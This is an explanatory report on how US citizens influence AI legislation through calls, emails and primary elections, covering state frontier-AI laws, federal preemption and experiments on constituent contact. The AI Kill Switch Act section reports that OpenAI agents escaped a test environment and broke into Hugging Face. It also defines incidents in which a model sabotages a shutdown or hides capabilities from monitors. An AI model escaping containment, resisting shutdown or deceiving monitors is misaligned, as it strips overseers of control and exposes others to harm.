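# How citizens influence legislators on AI policy through constituent contact and primary elections

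## How citizens can reach a US legislator, and which AI decisions are at stake

US citizens influence legislators on artificial intelligence (AI) policy mainly by contacting their offices and by voting on who holds their seats, which a party primary decides in most districts. Constituent contact means a call, letter, email, visit or town-hall question to a legislator's office from a constituent, a person who lives in the area the legislator represents. AI became a regular subject of constituent contact and elections in 2025 and 2026, as states passed the first safety laws for the most powerful AI models and Congress argued over whether to override them.

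### Who represents a citizen

A resident of any of the fifty states has one member in the US House of Representatives, two US senators, and usually two state legislators, since every state except Nebraska has a two-chamber legislature. The 435 House members each represent about 760,000 people and face re-election every two years. A senator serves six years and represents a whole state, from roughly 580,000 people in Wyoming to more than 39 million in California.

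State seats vary even more in number of constituents. A member of New Hampshire's lower house has about 3,400, a member of Utah's about 44,000, and a member of New York's about 135,000. A California state senator has close to a million, more than a US House member. If one constituent in a thousand writes about an AI bill, the New Hampshire legislator gets three or four letters and can call every sender that evening. A US House member gets about 760, which staff have to sort and count. Many state legislators also have little or no personal staff, so a caller has a fair chance of speaking to the legislator.

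Which legislator to contact depends on who can vote on the matter. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's lower house, proposed a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew it earlier in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it in the coming session (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A Utah resident who cares about that bill should call a state legislator. Calling one of Utah's US senators would help only if Congress were about to block such laws.

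### Two-stage elections

Most US legislators win their seats in two stages. A primary narrows the field, and a general election in November fills the seat. In most other democracies, parties choose candidates under their own rules rather than through state-run primaries.

States run primaries under different rules, which determine who may vote. In a closed primary, which New York uses, only voters registered with a party may vote in that party's primary. In an open primary, as in Michigan, any voter may pick either party's ballot, but only one. Many states admit independents but exclude members of the other party. California and Washington hold top-two primaries, in which all candidates appear on one ballot, every voter may take part, and the two leading candidates go on to November even if they belong to the same party. Several states, most of them in the South, add a runoff. In Texas, if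 no candidate wins more than half the primary vote, the top two compete in a second vote some weeks later.

New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, went through the full election cycle in 2025 and 2026. Because its Democratic incumbent, Jerry Nadler, was retiring and not running again, it was an open seat. Candidates entered the race during the autumn of 2025. Voters registered with another party had until mid-February 2026 to switch in order to vote in the Democratic primary, and the candidates then gathered signatures from registered Democrats to get onto the ballot. The primary was on 23 June and the general election on 3 November, and the new member takes office in January 2027.

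The June primary mattered most of those dates. Nadler had won the 2024 general election with about 80% of the vote, and Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* described the primary beforehand as the contest that would probably decide his successor. The seat, like most House seats, is safe, meaning that one party is almost certain to win the general election. Independents and Republicans in the 12th district could vote in November, but not in the primary that probably chose the member.

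Outside groups also concentrate their spending on primaries. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Two super PAC networks backed by AI money fought over the 12th district, where Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law, lost the primary. One is Leading the Future, which gets most of its money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The other is Public First, whose related nonprofit received $20 million from Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. Both networks accept some safeguards, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), and they differ most over whether a single federal standard should displace state laws.

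### State safety laws

Three states have passed safety laws for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also requires companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. CNBC reported that before signing, Hochul pressed legislators to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties, which brought the law closer to California's. Leading the Future had opposed the stronger version but supported the final one.

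Illinois's law, SB 315, goes further on one point by requiring annual independent safety audits of frontier AI companies. It is the first in the country to do so, as Representative Lori Trahan (2026) points out in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*. But the strictest state bills have mostly failed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills through June 2026, found that the versions that became law were modest and close to what the industry already did. A bill's wording can therefore matter as much to a citizen as whether it passes, and the wording often changes late, in talks that few constituents follow.

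### Federal preemption

Preemption is when a federal law overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted no general preemption of state AI laws, though Republicans have tried several times. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund.

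Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law this way. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces his argument through each federal action since the order. But states can narrow their own laws without a court ruling against them. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a narrower one in May 2026, while suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were still undecided.

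The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July 2026. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, undergo an annual independent audit and report serious incidents. In exchange, states could not place new obligations on developers in those areas. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as examples of the laws this clause targets. A June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

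Since the November election, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Trahan has been rewriting the bill around what she calls floor preemption. The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. A state like Illinois could lose its audit requirement under the July text but keep it under a floor, provided its audits were stricter than the federal ones. It is still undecided who would determine which law is stricter.

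At a panel on 1 December that Keith covered, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued for one national standard. He said that states may define AI products differently, and that the cost of complying with inconsistent rules falls hardest on small firms, some of which may leave a state. Fiefia replied for the states that "three years is a lifetime in AI", too long to stop them from responding to new risks. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud with the states. Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. They are closer than one might expect from the word "preemption", and much of their disagreement is about how strong the federal standard would be. A constituent who only tells an office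 to "oppose preemption" doesn't tell it how strong a federal standard they want.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The version on Lieu's website covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. The bill applies to companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

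These companies would have to keep the technical means to stop a model running, cut off its users or shut it down entirely. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. The term includes a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its capabilities from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct nobody intended. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue emergency orders to the company, up to a shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

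Callers do not always get an accurate account of the bill. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a web page with a script for phoning Congress, lists testing before deployment among the bill's requirements, but the version on Lieu's website does not require it.

The FRONTIER Act also contains an emergency power, but gives it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. That power would be the only federal means of restricting a frontier model on those grounds, so Congress would probably have to reconcile the two bills to pass both. Others doubt that shutdown is the right focus. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, favours mandatory monitoring (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

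Neither bill has become law. In September the Senate blocked a related bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, that would have required developers to give humans a way to shut their systems down. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and the sponsors of H.R. 9917 and H.R. 9925 would then have to introduce them again.

### Data centres

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, are mostly a local and state matter. Limits on them range from zoning rules to bans on new construction, and residents usually argue for them by citing electricity bills, water and noise. In November 2026, voters in ten states decided more than 40 local data-centre measures and, by Trahan's account, chose limits in all but one. Congress may also take up the issue. Democrats plan to introduce many bills on AI systems and data-centre development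 in January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

### From a citizen's action to a vote

For either route to work, a citizen must act, the legislator's office must notice, the legislator's beliefs or incentives must then change, and that change must alter a vote or a priority.

A constituent who phones a House member about H.R. 9917 using the 5 Calls script gives a city and ZIP code and asks the member to cosponsor the bill, or publicly sign on as a supporter. Callers who reach voicemail should leave a full street address so that the office tallies the call. If staff record the call and pass the count on, the member may learn that people in the district care about AI more than expected, which changes the member's beliefs. A member who already knew this may now worry about losing votes, which changes the member's incentives.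 Either change could lead the member to cosponsor the bill, ask a question at a hearing or speak to the committee chair.

Citizens' efforts to influence a legislator can fail at any step, and they can also appear to have worked when they didn't. A member who cosponsors a bill after a hundred calls may have planned to do so anyway. Campaigns tend to direct calls at legislators they think they can win over, so simply comparing members who got many calls with members who got few would overstate the effect of the calls.

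Citizens can influence a legislator by voting in a primary. Legislators will notice the result, but it is hard to interpret because candidates differ on many subjects and AI may have had little to do with how people voted. Replacing a House member can change policy, but it changes only one vote of 435. Any wider effect comes through other politicians who watch the race. Molly White, a researcher who follows the technology industry's political spending, told NPR in a report carried by Michigan Public that whichever super PAC wins will use its victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates".

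Changing a legislator's vote may not be enough to change the law. Most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster, and Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

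## What happens to a message inside a legislator's office

Junior staff read most of what constituents send to Congress, and the member usually sees at most a count of it. In a House office, an aide called the legislative correspondent does most of this work, sorting the mail and drafting replies with help from interns. Staff in 107 House offices described the process in 2013 and 2014 for Abernathy's doctoral dissertation, *Legislative Correspondence Management Practices* (2015). The survey is old and covers only a quarter of the House, partly because 192 offices had rules against answering surveys. However, the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, says offices still handle mail much as they did 40 years ago, with newer software.

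### How much mail Congress gets

At a House hearing on 17 December 2025, Beth Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, gave the most recent total, saying that constituents make more than 81 million calls to Congress every year. The hearing transcript, the Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026), gives no source for the figure. Divided evenly among 535 members, that would be about 2,900 calls a week each, not counting email.

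Offices reported far fewer contacts a decade earlier. The most common answer in Abernathy's survey was 1,000 to 1,499 contacts of all kinds in an average week. About a third of offices could receive more than 2,500 in a busy week.

Michael Neblo, a political scientist at Ohio State University, told the same hearing about a survey of 1,000 citizens in which at most one in five had contacted their member in the past year. A House district has around 590,000 adults, so a fifth would be nearly 120,000 people, which makes Noveck's figure more plausible than it first looks. In written testimony, Neblo (2025) added that college graduates were overrepresented among the people who got in touch, most of whom used low-effort digital channels such as email and online petitions.

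Offices also help constituents deal with federal agencies, for example over a late benefit payment. This casework competes with opinion mail for the same office budget. It was nearing a "boiling point" by August 2026, according to Roll Call's *Casework strained to a breaking point, report says* (2026).

### From the inbox to the database

Suppose two residents of the same district want their House member to cosponsor the AI Kill Switch Act. One sends an email through the member's website on Sunday night, and the other phones the Washington office on Monday morning.

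Staff first check that both people live in the district. About three-quarters of Abernathy's offices made writers enter a nine-digit ZIP code before the message box appeared, and their websites rejected codes from outside the district. The aide who answers the phone asks for an address, or at least a ZIP code. A town's name may not be enough. The district of Cliff Bentz, an Oregon Republican, skirts the city of Bend, so only some people with a Bend address live in it. Bentz's office checks the addresses on emails and gives district residents priority, according to The Bend Bulletin's *Keep calling and emailing Congress, but they may not respond*. Petitions often fail this check. Staff do not enter signatures that lack full addresses, so a group that delivers 500 names may add nothing to the count.

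The office's database then stores the email's full text automatically, but it includes the call only if someone types in a summary. Nearly all the offices in Abernathy's study recorded emails, but 21% did not record phone calls, and several logged a call only when the caller needed a reply. A caller who asks for a written answer is therefore more likely to leave a lasting record. Offices were least likely to record social media messages. Ten recorded those from Facebook, and six recorded those from Twitter.

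Staff then label each message. In Abernathy's survey, 89% of offices noted the issue, but only 64% always noted which side the sender took. If an office files the email and the call under "technology" without a position, a search will not separate them from messages against the bill. Staff can still read the writer's reasons in the email, but they can see the caller's reasons only if the aide wrote them down.

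The software also groups emails that share much of their wording. If the Sunday writer had pasted in a campaign's text, staff would have handled the email in a batch with the other copies. An email in the writer's own words stays outside the batches, and some staff find personalised messages by checking the emails the software did not group.

### The weekly mail report

In most offices, the correspondent compiles a weekly mail report for colleagues who have not read the mail. The report omits most of the messages' remaining content. Of the 84 offices that described their reports to Abernathy, 14 gave only totals, such as the number of messages received. Another 41 listed only the top issues, usually three or five, and 29 listed every issue. Only nine said they counted messages for and against. Others may have done so through their labels, which the survey did not ask about.

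In an office that gets 1,200 contacts a week, 40 messages about the Kill Switch Act in one week could easily be too few to put the bill on a top-five list. If the same 40 people spread their messages over two months, the bill would almost certainly miss the list every week. This is one reason campaigns ask everyone to write at once.

Many of the people who might act on the report never receive it. Of the offices that produced one, 78% sent it to the chief of staff, half to the member, and only 44% to legislative assistants, the aides who research bills and recommend positions. The aide who covers AI may therefore not know that anyone wrote about the bill. Staff can still search the database, and often do before a vote or a speech, but they can find the balance of opinion there only if someone recorded it.

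### The reply

Constituents who call usually get an answer on the phone and no letter. Those who email get a letter from the office's library of approved replies if one fits, but someone has to write a reply when the subject is new. Legislative assistants drafted new replies in 58% of the offices Abernathy studied, legislative directors edited them in 60%, and the member approved them in roughly 40%. The first few messages about a new bill may therefore make senior staff decide what the member's position is, which the five-hundredth message cannot do.

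Twenty-one offices sometimes attached original messages to the mail report. Staff chose messages that were unusual or important, that represented a large batch, or that raised a question they needed help to answer. One office picked out messages from prominent people in the district. Most offices did not attach messages at all, which Abernathy found odd given how highly staff said they valued personalised ones.

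### What staff say about influence

In a survey for the Congressional Management Foundation's *Perceptions of Citizen Advocacy on Capitol Hill* (2011), House and Senate staff described constituents as very influential. Between October and December 2010, 260 staff completed the survey online. Of these, 194 senior managers and mail staff answered the main question, which was how much influence various approaches to the Washington office might have if the member had "not already arrived at a firm decision on an issue".

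| Approach | A lot of influence | Some influence |
|---|---|---|
| Visit from a constituent | 46% | 51% |
| Contact from a constituent who represents others | 36% | 60% |
| Individualised letter | 20% | 70% |
| Individualised email | 19% | 69% |
| Phone call | 14% | 72% |
| Visit from a lobbyist | 8% | 74% |
| Form letter | 1% | 53% |
| Form email | 1% | 50% |

Half of staff said form emails had some influence, but almost none said they had a lot. One reason is that many staff doubt the senders' involvement, with 53% in the same survey agreeing that most campaigns of identical messages are sent without constituents' knowledge or approval. The foundation later concluded, in *More Research Demonstrates the Ineffectiveness of Mass Email Campaigns to Congress*, that such campaigns were becoming less effective.

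The share of staff who said that constituent visits would have some or a lot of influence on an undecided lawmaker changed little over the years, from 99% in 2004 to 97% in 2010 and 94% in 2015, according to the Congressional Management Foundation's *Citizen Centric Advocacy* (2017). Partnership for the Public Good's *Congressional Management Foundation Releases Report* puts the share at 92% for individualised emails. Most staff (91%) also said that information about a bill's impact on their district or state would be helpful.

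The foundation also found that about 70% of staff said fewer than 50 personalised messages would be enough for their office to consider doing what the senders asked, if the member had not already made up their mind. That is very few in a district of 760,000 people, but considering a request may mean only a short conversation between two aides.

Staff have reasons to overstate constituents' influence. An aide who says that constituents hardly matter is admitting that the office neglects part of its job, and many of the respondents spent their days on the mail. The question was also hypothetical, and nobody compared the answers with what members later did. The foundation's mission is to promote citizen engagement, and its partners included Convio, which sold online advocacy software. Experiments that track actual votes better show how much contact matters.

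Lobbyists tend to give a different account, crediting long acquaintance with staff, expert information and good timing. They see constituent mail mainly as support for a case that someone also makes in person. Their account needs discounting too, since they are selling their own services. The foundation reported that personal contact from constituents outranked lobbyists, but for emails the gap was only 88% to 82%, small for a sample of 194. Staff partly agreed with the lobbyists about relationships. Asked what advocacy groups should do more of to build relationships with an office, 79% said the groups should get to know the legislative assistant who handles their issue.

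### Messages written with AI

Language models can now write a personal-sounding message in seconds. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether legislators would treat such messages differently from ones written by people. They describe the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Undergraduates wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Kreps and Kriner used these as examples for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to write new ones. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators.

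Kreps and Kriner treated a reply as a sign that the office had found the email credible. Overall, the reply rate was only about 2 percentage points lower for AI-written emails than for human-written ones. The rates were almost identical on gun control and health care. On education, the AI-written emails had a slightly higher reply rate, though this could have been chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, their reply rate was about 4 points lower.

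A reply shows that staff did not discard the email, but not that they believed it or told the legislator about it. An office that sends everyone a stock letter would reply to human-written and GPT-3 emails alike. Some recipients noticed mistakes. One GPT-3 email introduced its author as Rebecca Johnson, "a single father raising a daughter". Current models make far fewer such errors, so the gap in reply rates would probably be smaller today, unless staff have become more suspicious.

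Earlier floods of messages were easier to spot. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telecoms, received 21.7 million comments on its internet rules. Only 6% were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of the total. Congressional software detects campaigns by their shared wording. A language model can defeat this check by giving every sender different wording.

Ken Ward, who runs the House's digital service, told the December 2025 hearing that citizens and advocacy groups were already using AI to reach Congress, but he gave no numbers. In Britain, EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that about half the emails to one Labour MP's office now involve AI in some form. That estimate comes from a single caseworker, and an MP's caseworkers deal largely with requests for help rather than opinions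 on bills. BriefTea's *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes* reports that complaints to local councils that once ran to two pages are now often ten times longer.

A clearer case of AI-assisted lobbying occurred in Sydney, Australia, in 2026, when supporters of a go-kart track used AI to help send the city council 3,682 submissions. The council's previous record for a development application was 800. *Building the Canals Before the Flood* (Scully and Henderson 2026) puts the total at 345,000 words, or 45 days of reading for council staff. The submissions averaged only 94 words, so the burden came more from the number of senders than from the length of what they sent. Many of the senders were probably real supporters who would not otherwise have written.

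### Offices that use AI

Congressional offices are adopting AI too. By the December 2025 hearing, 150 House members' offices had licences for Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and the House planned to offer them to every office in January 2026. In the written testimony *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, Ward (2025) said that offices were already using AI to draft form letters, but that each office still analysed trends in its mail by hand. Ward described AI sorting of constituents' emails as a future use. The House had already started to sort casework with AI, however, through a pilot called CaseCompass, which groups requests from 14 offices by federal agency and type of problem. Indigov, a private firm, sells software that helps offices sort and answer mass email automatically.

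AI drafts could save staff a lot of time. In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (Fu, Newman and colleagues, 2023), 120 volunteers played legislative staff and answered three emails each. Those who could generate a full draft with GPT-3 took 8.5 minutes on average, against 16.4 for those who wrote unaided. About three-quarters of the text in their replies came from the AI, and they accepted the draft unchanged a quarter of the time. Real staff know their member's positions and might edit more. But aides learn what constituents think partly by writing replies, and an aide who approves a finished draft may read the original email less closely.

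Constituents may accept some use of AI in replies. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress*, which summarises experiments by Kreps and Maurice Jakesch, concludes that AI can increase trust by making replies more personal and responsive. Yet Neblo told the hearing that 80% of citizens he surveyed found AI chatbots unacceptable for substantive matters. People may object less to an aide using an AI draft than to a chatbot answering alone.

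Ward also proposed a shared store of constituent data, which could make messages harder to overlook. When one member invited others to cosponsor a bill, the invitation could automatically show the legislative assistant working on the decision how many constituents had written about the subject and what they thought, without going through the mail report. This would not make the office care more about the count, because, as LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress* argues, better technology lets Congress do more of what it already does without changing how much it values correspondence.

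### Whether effort still shows concern

Staff used to be able to infer from a personalised message that the sender cared enough to spend time on it. Suppose that 50 people in a district care strongly about AI and 1,000 care a little, and that only the first group would write their own emails. The office then gets 50 personalised emails, all from people who care strongly. If a chatbot cuts the work to a minute and a tenth of the second group also writes, the office gets 150 such emails, only a third of them from people who care strongly. Staff who realise this will give each email less weight, including those that took an hour to write. Kreps and Kriner expect legislators to respond by relying more on polls and town meetings.

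Text that is easy to produce does less harm to a simple count of senders, which never depended much on effort. Form emails take seconds to send, and half of staff still gave them some influence. Invented senders are a bigger danger to the count, because a ZIP code does not prove who is writing. Abernathy notes that political scientists have themselves used false addresses to contact offices.

Phone calls and visits still take some effort, so staff will probably give them more weight relative to email, although AI systems can now make phone calls too. Emails can still inform an office. If a nurse explains how a local hospital uses an AI system and what went wrong with it, those facts are useful even if a chatbot edited the email, and an aide can phone to check them. Campaign groups that offer tools for writing to lawmakers, such as ControlAI, would therefore do well to ask each person for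 details that only they could supply.

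## Experiments on whether constituent contact changes votes

Two experiments in state legislatures found that a few messages from constituents made legislators more likely to vote for a bill, by about 20 percentage points in New Hampshire and 12 in Michigan. These experiments are the best evidence that contact can change votes. But each covered a single issue, and both estimates are imprecise, so the true effects may well be smaller, especially in Congress.

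### The need for random assignment

Comparing legislators' votes with the number of messages they got would be misleading, because groups choose whom to contact. Suppose a group asks its supporters to call 40 legislators who already lean its way, 70% of whom would vote yes even without calls, and skips 60 others, 40% of whom would vote yes. Even if the calls change nobody's mind, support will be 30 points higher among the legislators who got them.

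Comparing votes before and after a campaign has a similar flaw. In 1985 the US House rejected a strong hazardous waste cleanup bill in favour of a weaker one. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, then mobilised its network in more than 200 districts, and after five months a stronger bill passed by 391 votes to 33. The pressure may have caused the reversal, but the House had passed a similar bill by a wide margin the year before, so many members were already open to the idea.

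The distortion can also hide a real effect, because campaigns often make their most urgent appeals for bills that are about to lose. In New Hampshire, Citizens Count's *Want to influence votes in the NH House?* compared all the online testimony submitted in 2025 with the votes of House committees, and the two matched about half the time. Testimony could still have had an effect, by saving several bills that would otherwise have lost. Many of the people who testified also probably lived outside the committee members' districts.

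Matsusaka (2025) compared 4,192 roll-call votes on 33 laws in ten states with majority opinion in each legislator's district, and found that they matched 66% of the time. Legislators' own ideology explained their votes better than their constituents' opinions did, and competitive elections and media attention made no reliable difference. Matsusaka concludes that voters are represented mainly when they elect people who already agree with them. Even a close match between votes and local opinion would therefore not prove that legislators respond to pressure. The study suggests that elections matter more than pressure between them, but it did not measure the effect of constituent contact.

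In an experiment, researchers randomly choose which legislators get messages from constituents. If there are enough legislators, those who get messages and those who don't will be similar in party, beliefs and everything else that affects their votes. The messages are then the most likely explanation for any large gap in how the two groups vote.

### Emails in New Hampshire

Bergan (2023), in *Contacting your legislator?*, looks back on two experiments he ran with advocacy coalitions. In the first, published in 2009, a coalition for smoke-free workplaces called Clean Air Works for New Hampshire asked its supporters to email their state legislators. Bergan randomly assigned 120 legislators to a treatment group or a control group, and the coalition's software directed the emails only to the treatment group. Porter Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, describes the 120 as the state's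 legislators, but New Hampshire has 424, so most were not in the experiment.

Each legislator in the email group received only about three emails, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Most were probably form messages. Bergan examined two pivotal votes, one on whether to table the bill (set it aside) and one on whether to pass it, and estimated that the emails raised support on these votes by 20 percentage points.

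Three emails could have this effect because members of New Hampshire's lower house have so few constituents that they may hear from none of them about most bills. The emails could be all a member ever learns about local opinion on smoking at work.

New Hampshire adopted a smoke-free law covering restaurants and bars in 2007, by 224 votes to 117 in the House and 17 to 7 in the Senate. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Hampshire’s Smoke-Free Law is…* stresses the role of voters, who had replaced three senators opposed to the law with three who supported it. The bill would still have passed the Senate by 14 to 10 if opponents had kept those seats. But citizens were using both elections and contact with legislators to influence policy, and an experiment on emails measures only the effect of contact.

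### Phone calls in Michigan

Bergan and Richard Cole, a colleague at Michigan State University, tested phone calls in 2011 and published the results in 2015. The School-Community Health Alliance of Michigan and its partners were campaigning for Matt's Safe School Law, which would require every public school in the state to adopt an anti-bullying policy.

Bergan and Cole included all 148 state legislators. They first sorted them by chamber, party, past support for anti-bullying bills and similar traits, so that chance could not put most of the bill's supporters in one group. They then randomly assigned each legislator to a control group with no calls or to a group with a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls.

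According to Bergan, a political consulting firm phoned the legislators' constituents, read them a short description of the bill and asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it. If they agreed, the firm immediately connected them to the legislator's phone line. It spread the calls evenly over two weeks. The callers were real constituents, but most would probably not have called on their own.

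Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill in the final vote than those in the control group. The number of calls had no detectable effect. Bergan suggests that state legislators rarely hear from constituents about low-profile bills, so even a few calls may influence them.

Bergan and Cole also tested whether the calls worked better on legislators with any of ten characteristics, including gender, ideology, and how close their last election had been. Only party showed a statistically significant difference, and it was no longer significant once they corrected for having run ten tests. With ten independent tests, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

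### How precise the estimates are

*Writing Your Representatives* reports that both results were statistically significant, which usually means that chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time if the messages had no effect. A significant estimate can still be far from the true effect.

If Bergan divided the 120 New Hampshire legislators evenly, and half of them would have voted yes without any emails, the standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance, would be √(0.25/60 + 0.25/60), or about 9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval around a 20-point estimate would run from about 2 to 38 points. Combining two votes and adjusting for party could narrow the interval, but it would still be wide.

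A small experiment that finds a significant effect is also likely to exaggerate it. With a standard error of 9 points, an estimate must reach about 18 points to be significant. If the true effect were 8 points, only about one experiment in seven would find a significant effect, and its estimate would be more than double the true effect. Researchers are more likely to publish significant results, so readers are more likely to see these exaggerated estimates than the others.

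The Michigan estimate is probably somewhat more precise. A 12-point effect is statistically significant only if its standard error is about 6 points or less, so the 95% confidence interval could run from just above zero to about 24 points.

The experiment provides weaker evidence on whether more calls have a larger effect. If Bergan and Cole made their four groups about equal, each had about 37 legislators. Even if 85% of legislators supported the bill, the standard error for a comparison between two such groups would be about 8 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from making 65 calls instead of 22. The effect was slightly smaller in the 65-call group than in the other two groups that received calls, but chance could easily explain the difference.

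A later survey, *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017), also casts doubt on the value of volume. It starts from the idea that cheap technology has made the number of messages a weaker sign of strong feeling. According to National Affairs' summary, a larger number of messages had no effect on state legislators' responses on issues that matter more to voters, and a negative effect on issues that matter less. The survey did not record real votes, but its results, like those of the Michigan experiment, give campaigns little reason to expect their influence to grow in proportion to the number of messages.

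### Whether the effect would be as large for an AI bill

A Michigan House member represents about 90,000 people, and a US House member represents more than eight times as many. If the number of calls needed grows in proportion to population, 22 calls in Michigan correspond to about 185 in a US House district. Members of Congress also receive more calls. The average member gets about 2,900 a week, so 22 calls spread over two weeks would be less than half a percent of the total and might never appear in the weekly mail report.

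AI bills in state legislatures are closer to the conditions of the experiments. A New Hampshire representative who gets three emails about an AI safety bill may be in much the same position as one who got three about smoking, but a California state senator is not, because a senator there represents far more people.

Bergan warns that the effect would presumably be smaller on more publicised and polarising issues. Bullying got little media coverage, and the parties had no clear positions on it. Some AI bills also lack clear party positions. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, for example, are both bipartisan, so many members cannot simply follow their party. But AI gets far more coverage than school bullying policies did, so members have more sources of information and a few calls are less likely to change their view.

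Neither experiment tested how legislators respond when both supporters and opponents of a bill organise calls. Michigan's bill had critics, including at least one conservative Christian group and some Republican legislators who saw it as a way to promote gay rights, but there was little other campaigning on it. An AI bill may face opposition from companies, trade groups and super PACs, whose supporters could also call legislators.

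The effect may also depend on whether the legislator already agrees with the caller. Bergan describes surveys in which Daniel Butler and Adam Dynes asked state and local policymakers to rate a letter from a hypothetical constituent. The letter was randomly assigned to support or oppose a controversial policy. The policymakers judged the writer less knowledgeable when they disagreed with the letter.

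Bergan, Hillary Shulman and Dustin Carnahan repeated this test with elected local officials, using emails about the minimum wage. Officials who disagreed with an email rated its writer lower on all five measures, including sincerity and how well the writer represented the community. They were also more likely to think the email was a form message. In some versions, the writer summarised and cited a study, which made officials more likely to think the writer understood the issue. This worked better than claiming to have read a lot about the issue, and it did not lower officials' opinion of the writer in other ways. The researchers measured impressions, not votes, but citing a source takes a constituent little effort. Guides from the Sierra Club, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Christian Coalition did not recommend it.

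Legislators also talk to one another, which makes any experiment inside a legislature harder to interpret. A Michigan legislator who got 30 calls might have mentioned them to a colleague in the control group. If the calls made the first legislator 15 percentage points more likely to vote yes and the colleague 3 points more likely, the experiment would show an effect of only 12 points. An experiment can also overstate the effect. Party leaders sometimes let a few members break with the party on a bill. If one member gets calls and uses the last of that permission to vote yes, another may have to vote no, and the calls will seem to have gained a vote when the total has not changed.

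Bergan's experiments measured only votes for or against a bill, not whether messages affected its wording. This is a serious gap for AI safety laws, as the late bargaining over New York's RAISE Act showed. A legislator can help weaken a bill and still satisfy callers by voting for it.

### Later experiments

The closest thing to a replication is Alan Yan's *Do Interest Groups or Constituents Influence Roll-Call Votes?* (2020), which found that a phone call from an interest group's employee made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill. According to *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023), there was some evidence that calls from constituents did persuade them. This supports Bergan's results but is far from a firm confirmation.

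Camp and colleagues ran four experiments in two state legislatures between March 2016 and March 2018. They tested whether lobbyists could win legislators over with policy expertise, not whether constituents could do so by calling. The results therefore cannot refute Bergan's, but they show how hard it can be to change a legislator's public position.

The first experiment took place in the lower house of a southern state and covered 16 bills to help veterans. A disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature met legislators in their offices and briefed each on four of the bills, chosen at random. An employee of the legislature gave other legislators the same kind of briefing. The researchers then counted how many legislators cosponsored each bill.

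The other three experiments took place in a northern state and were about funding for higher education. In two of them, a private college's lobbyist sent legislators a one-page research report on a budget item, by email the first year and by email and post the next. In the third, the president of a trade association for colleges emailed legislators about student aid. Budget items do not get their own roll-call votes, so the researchers counted tweets of support instead.

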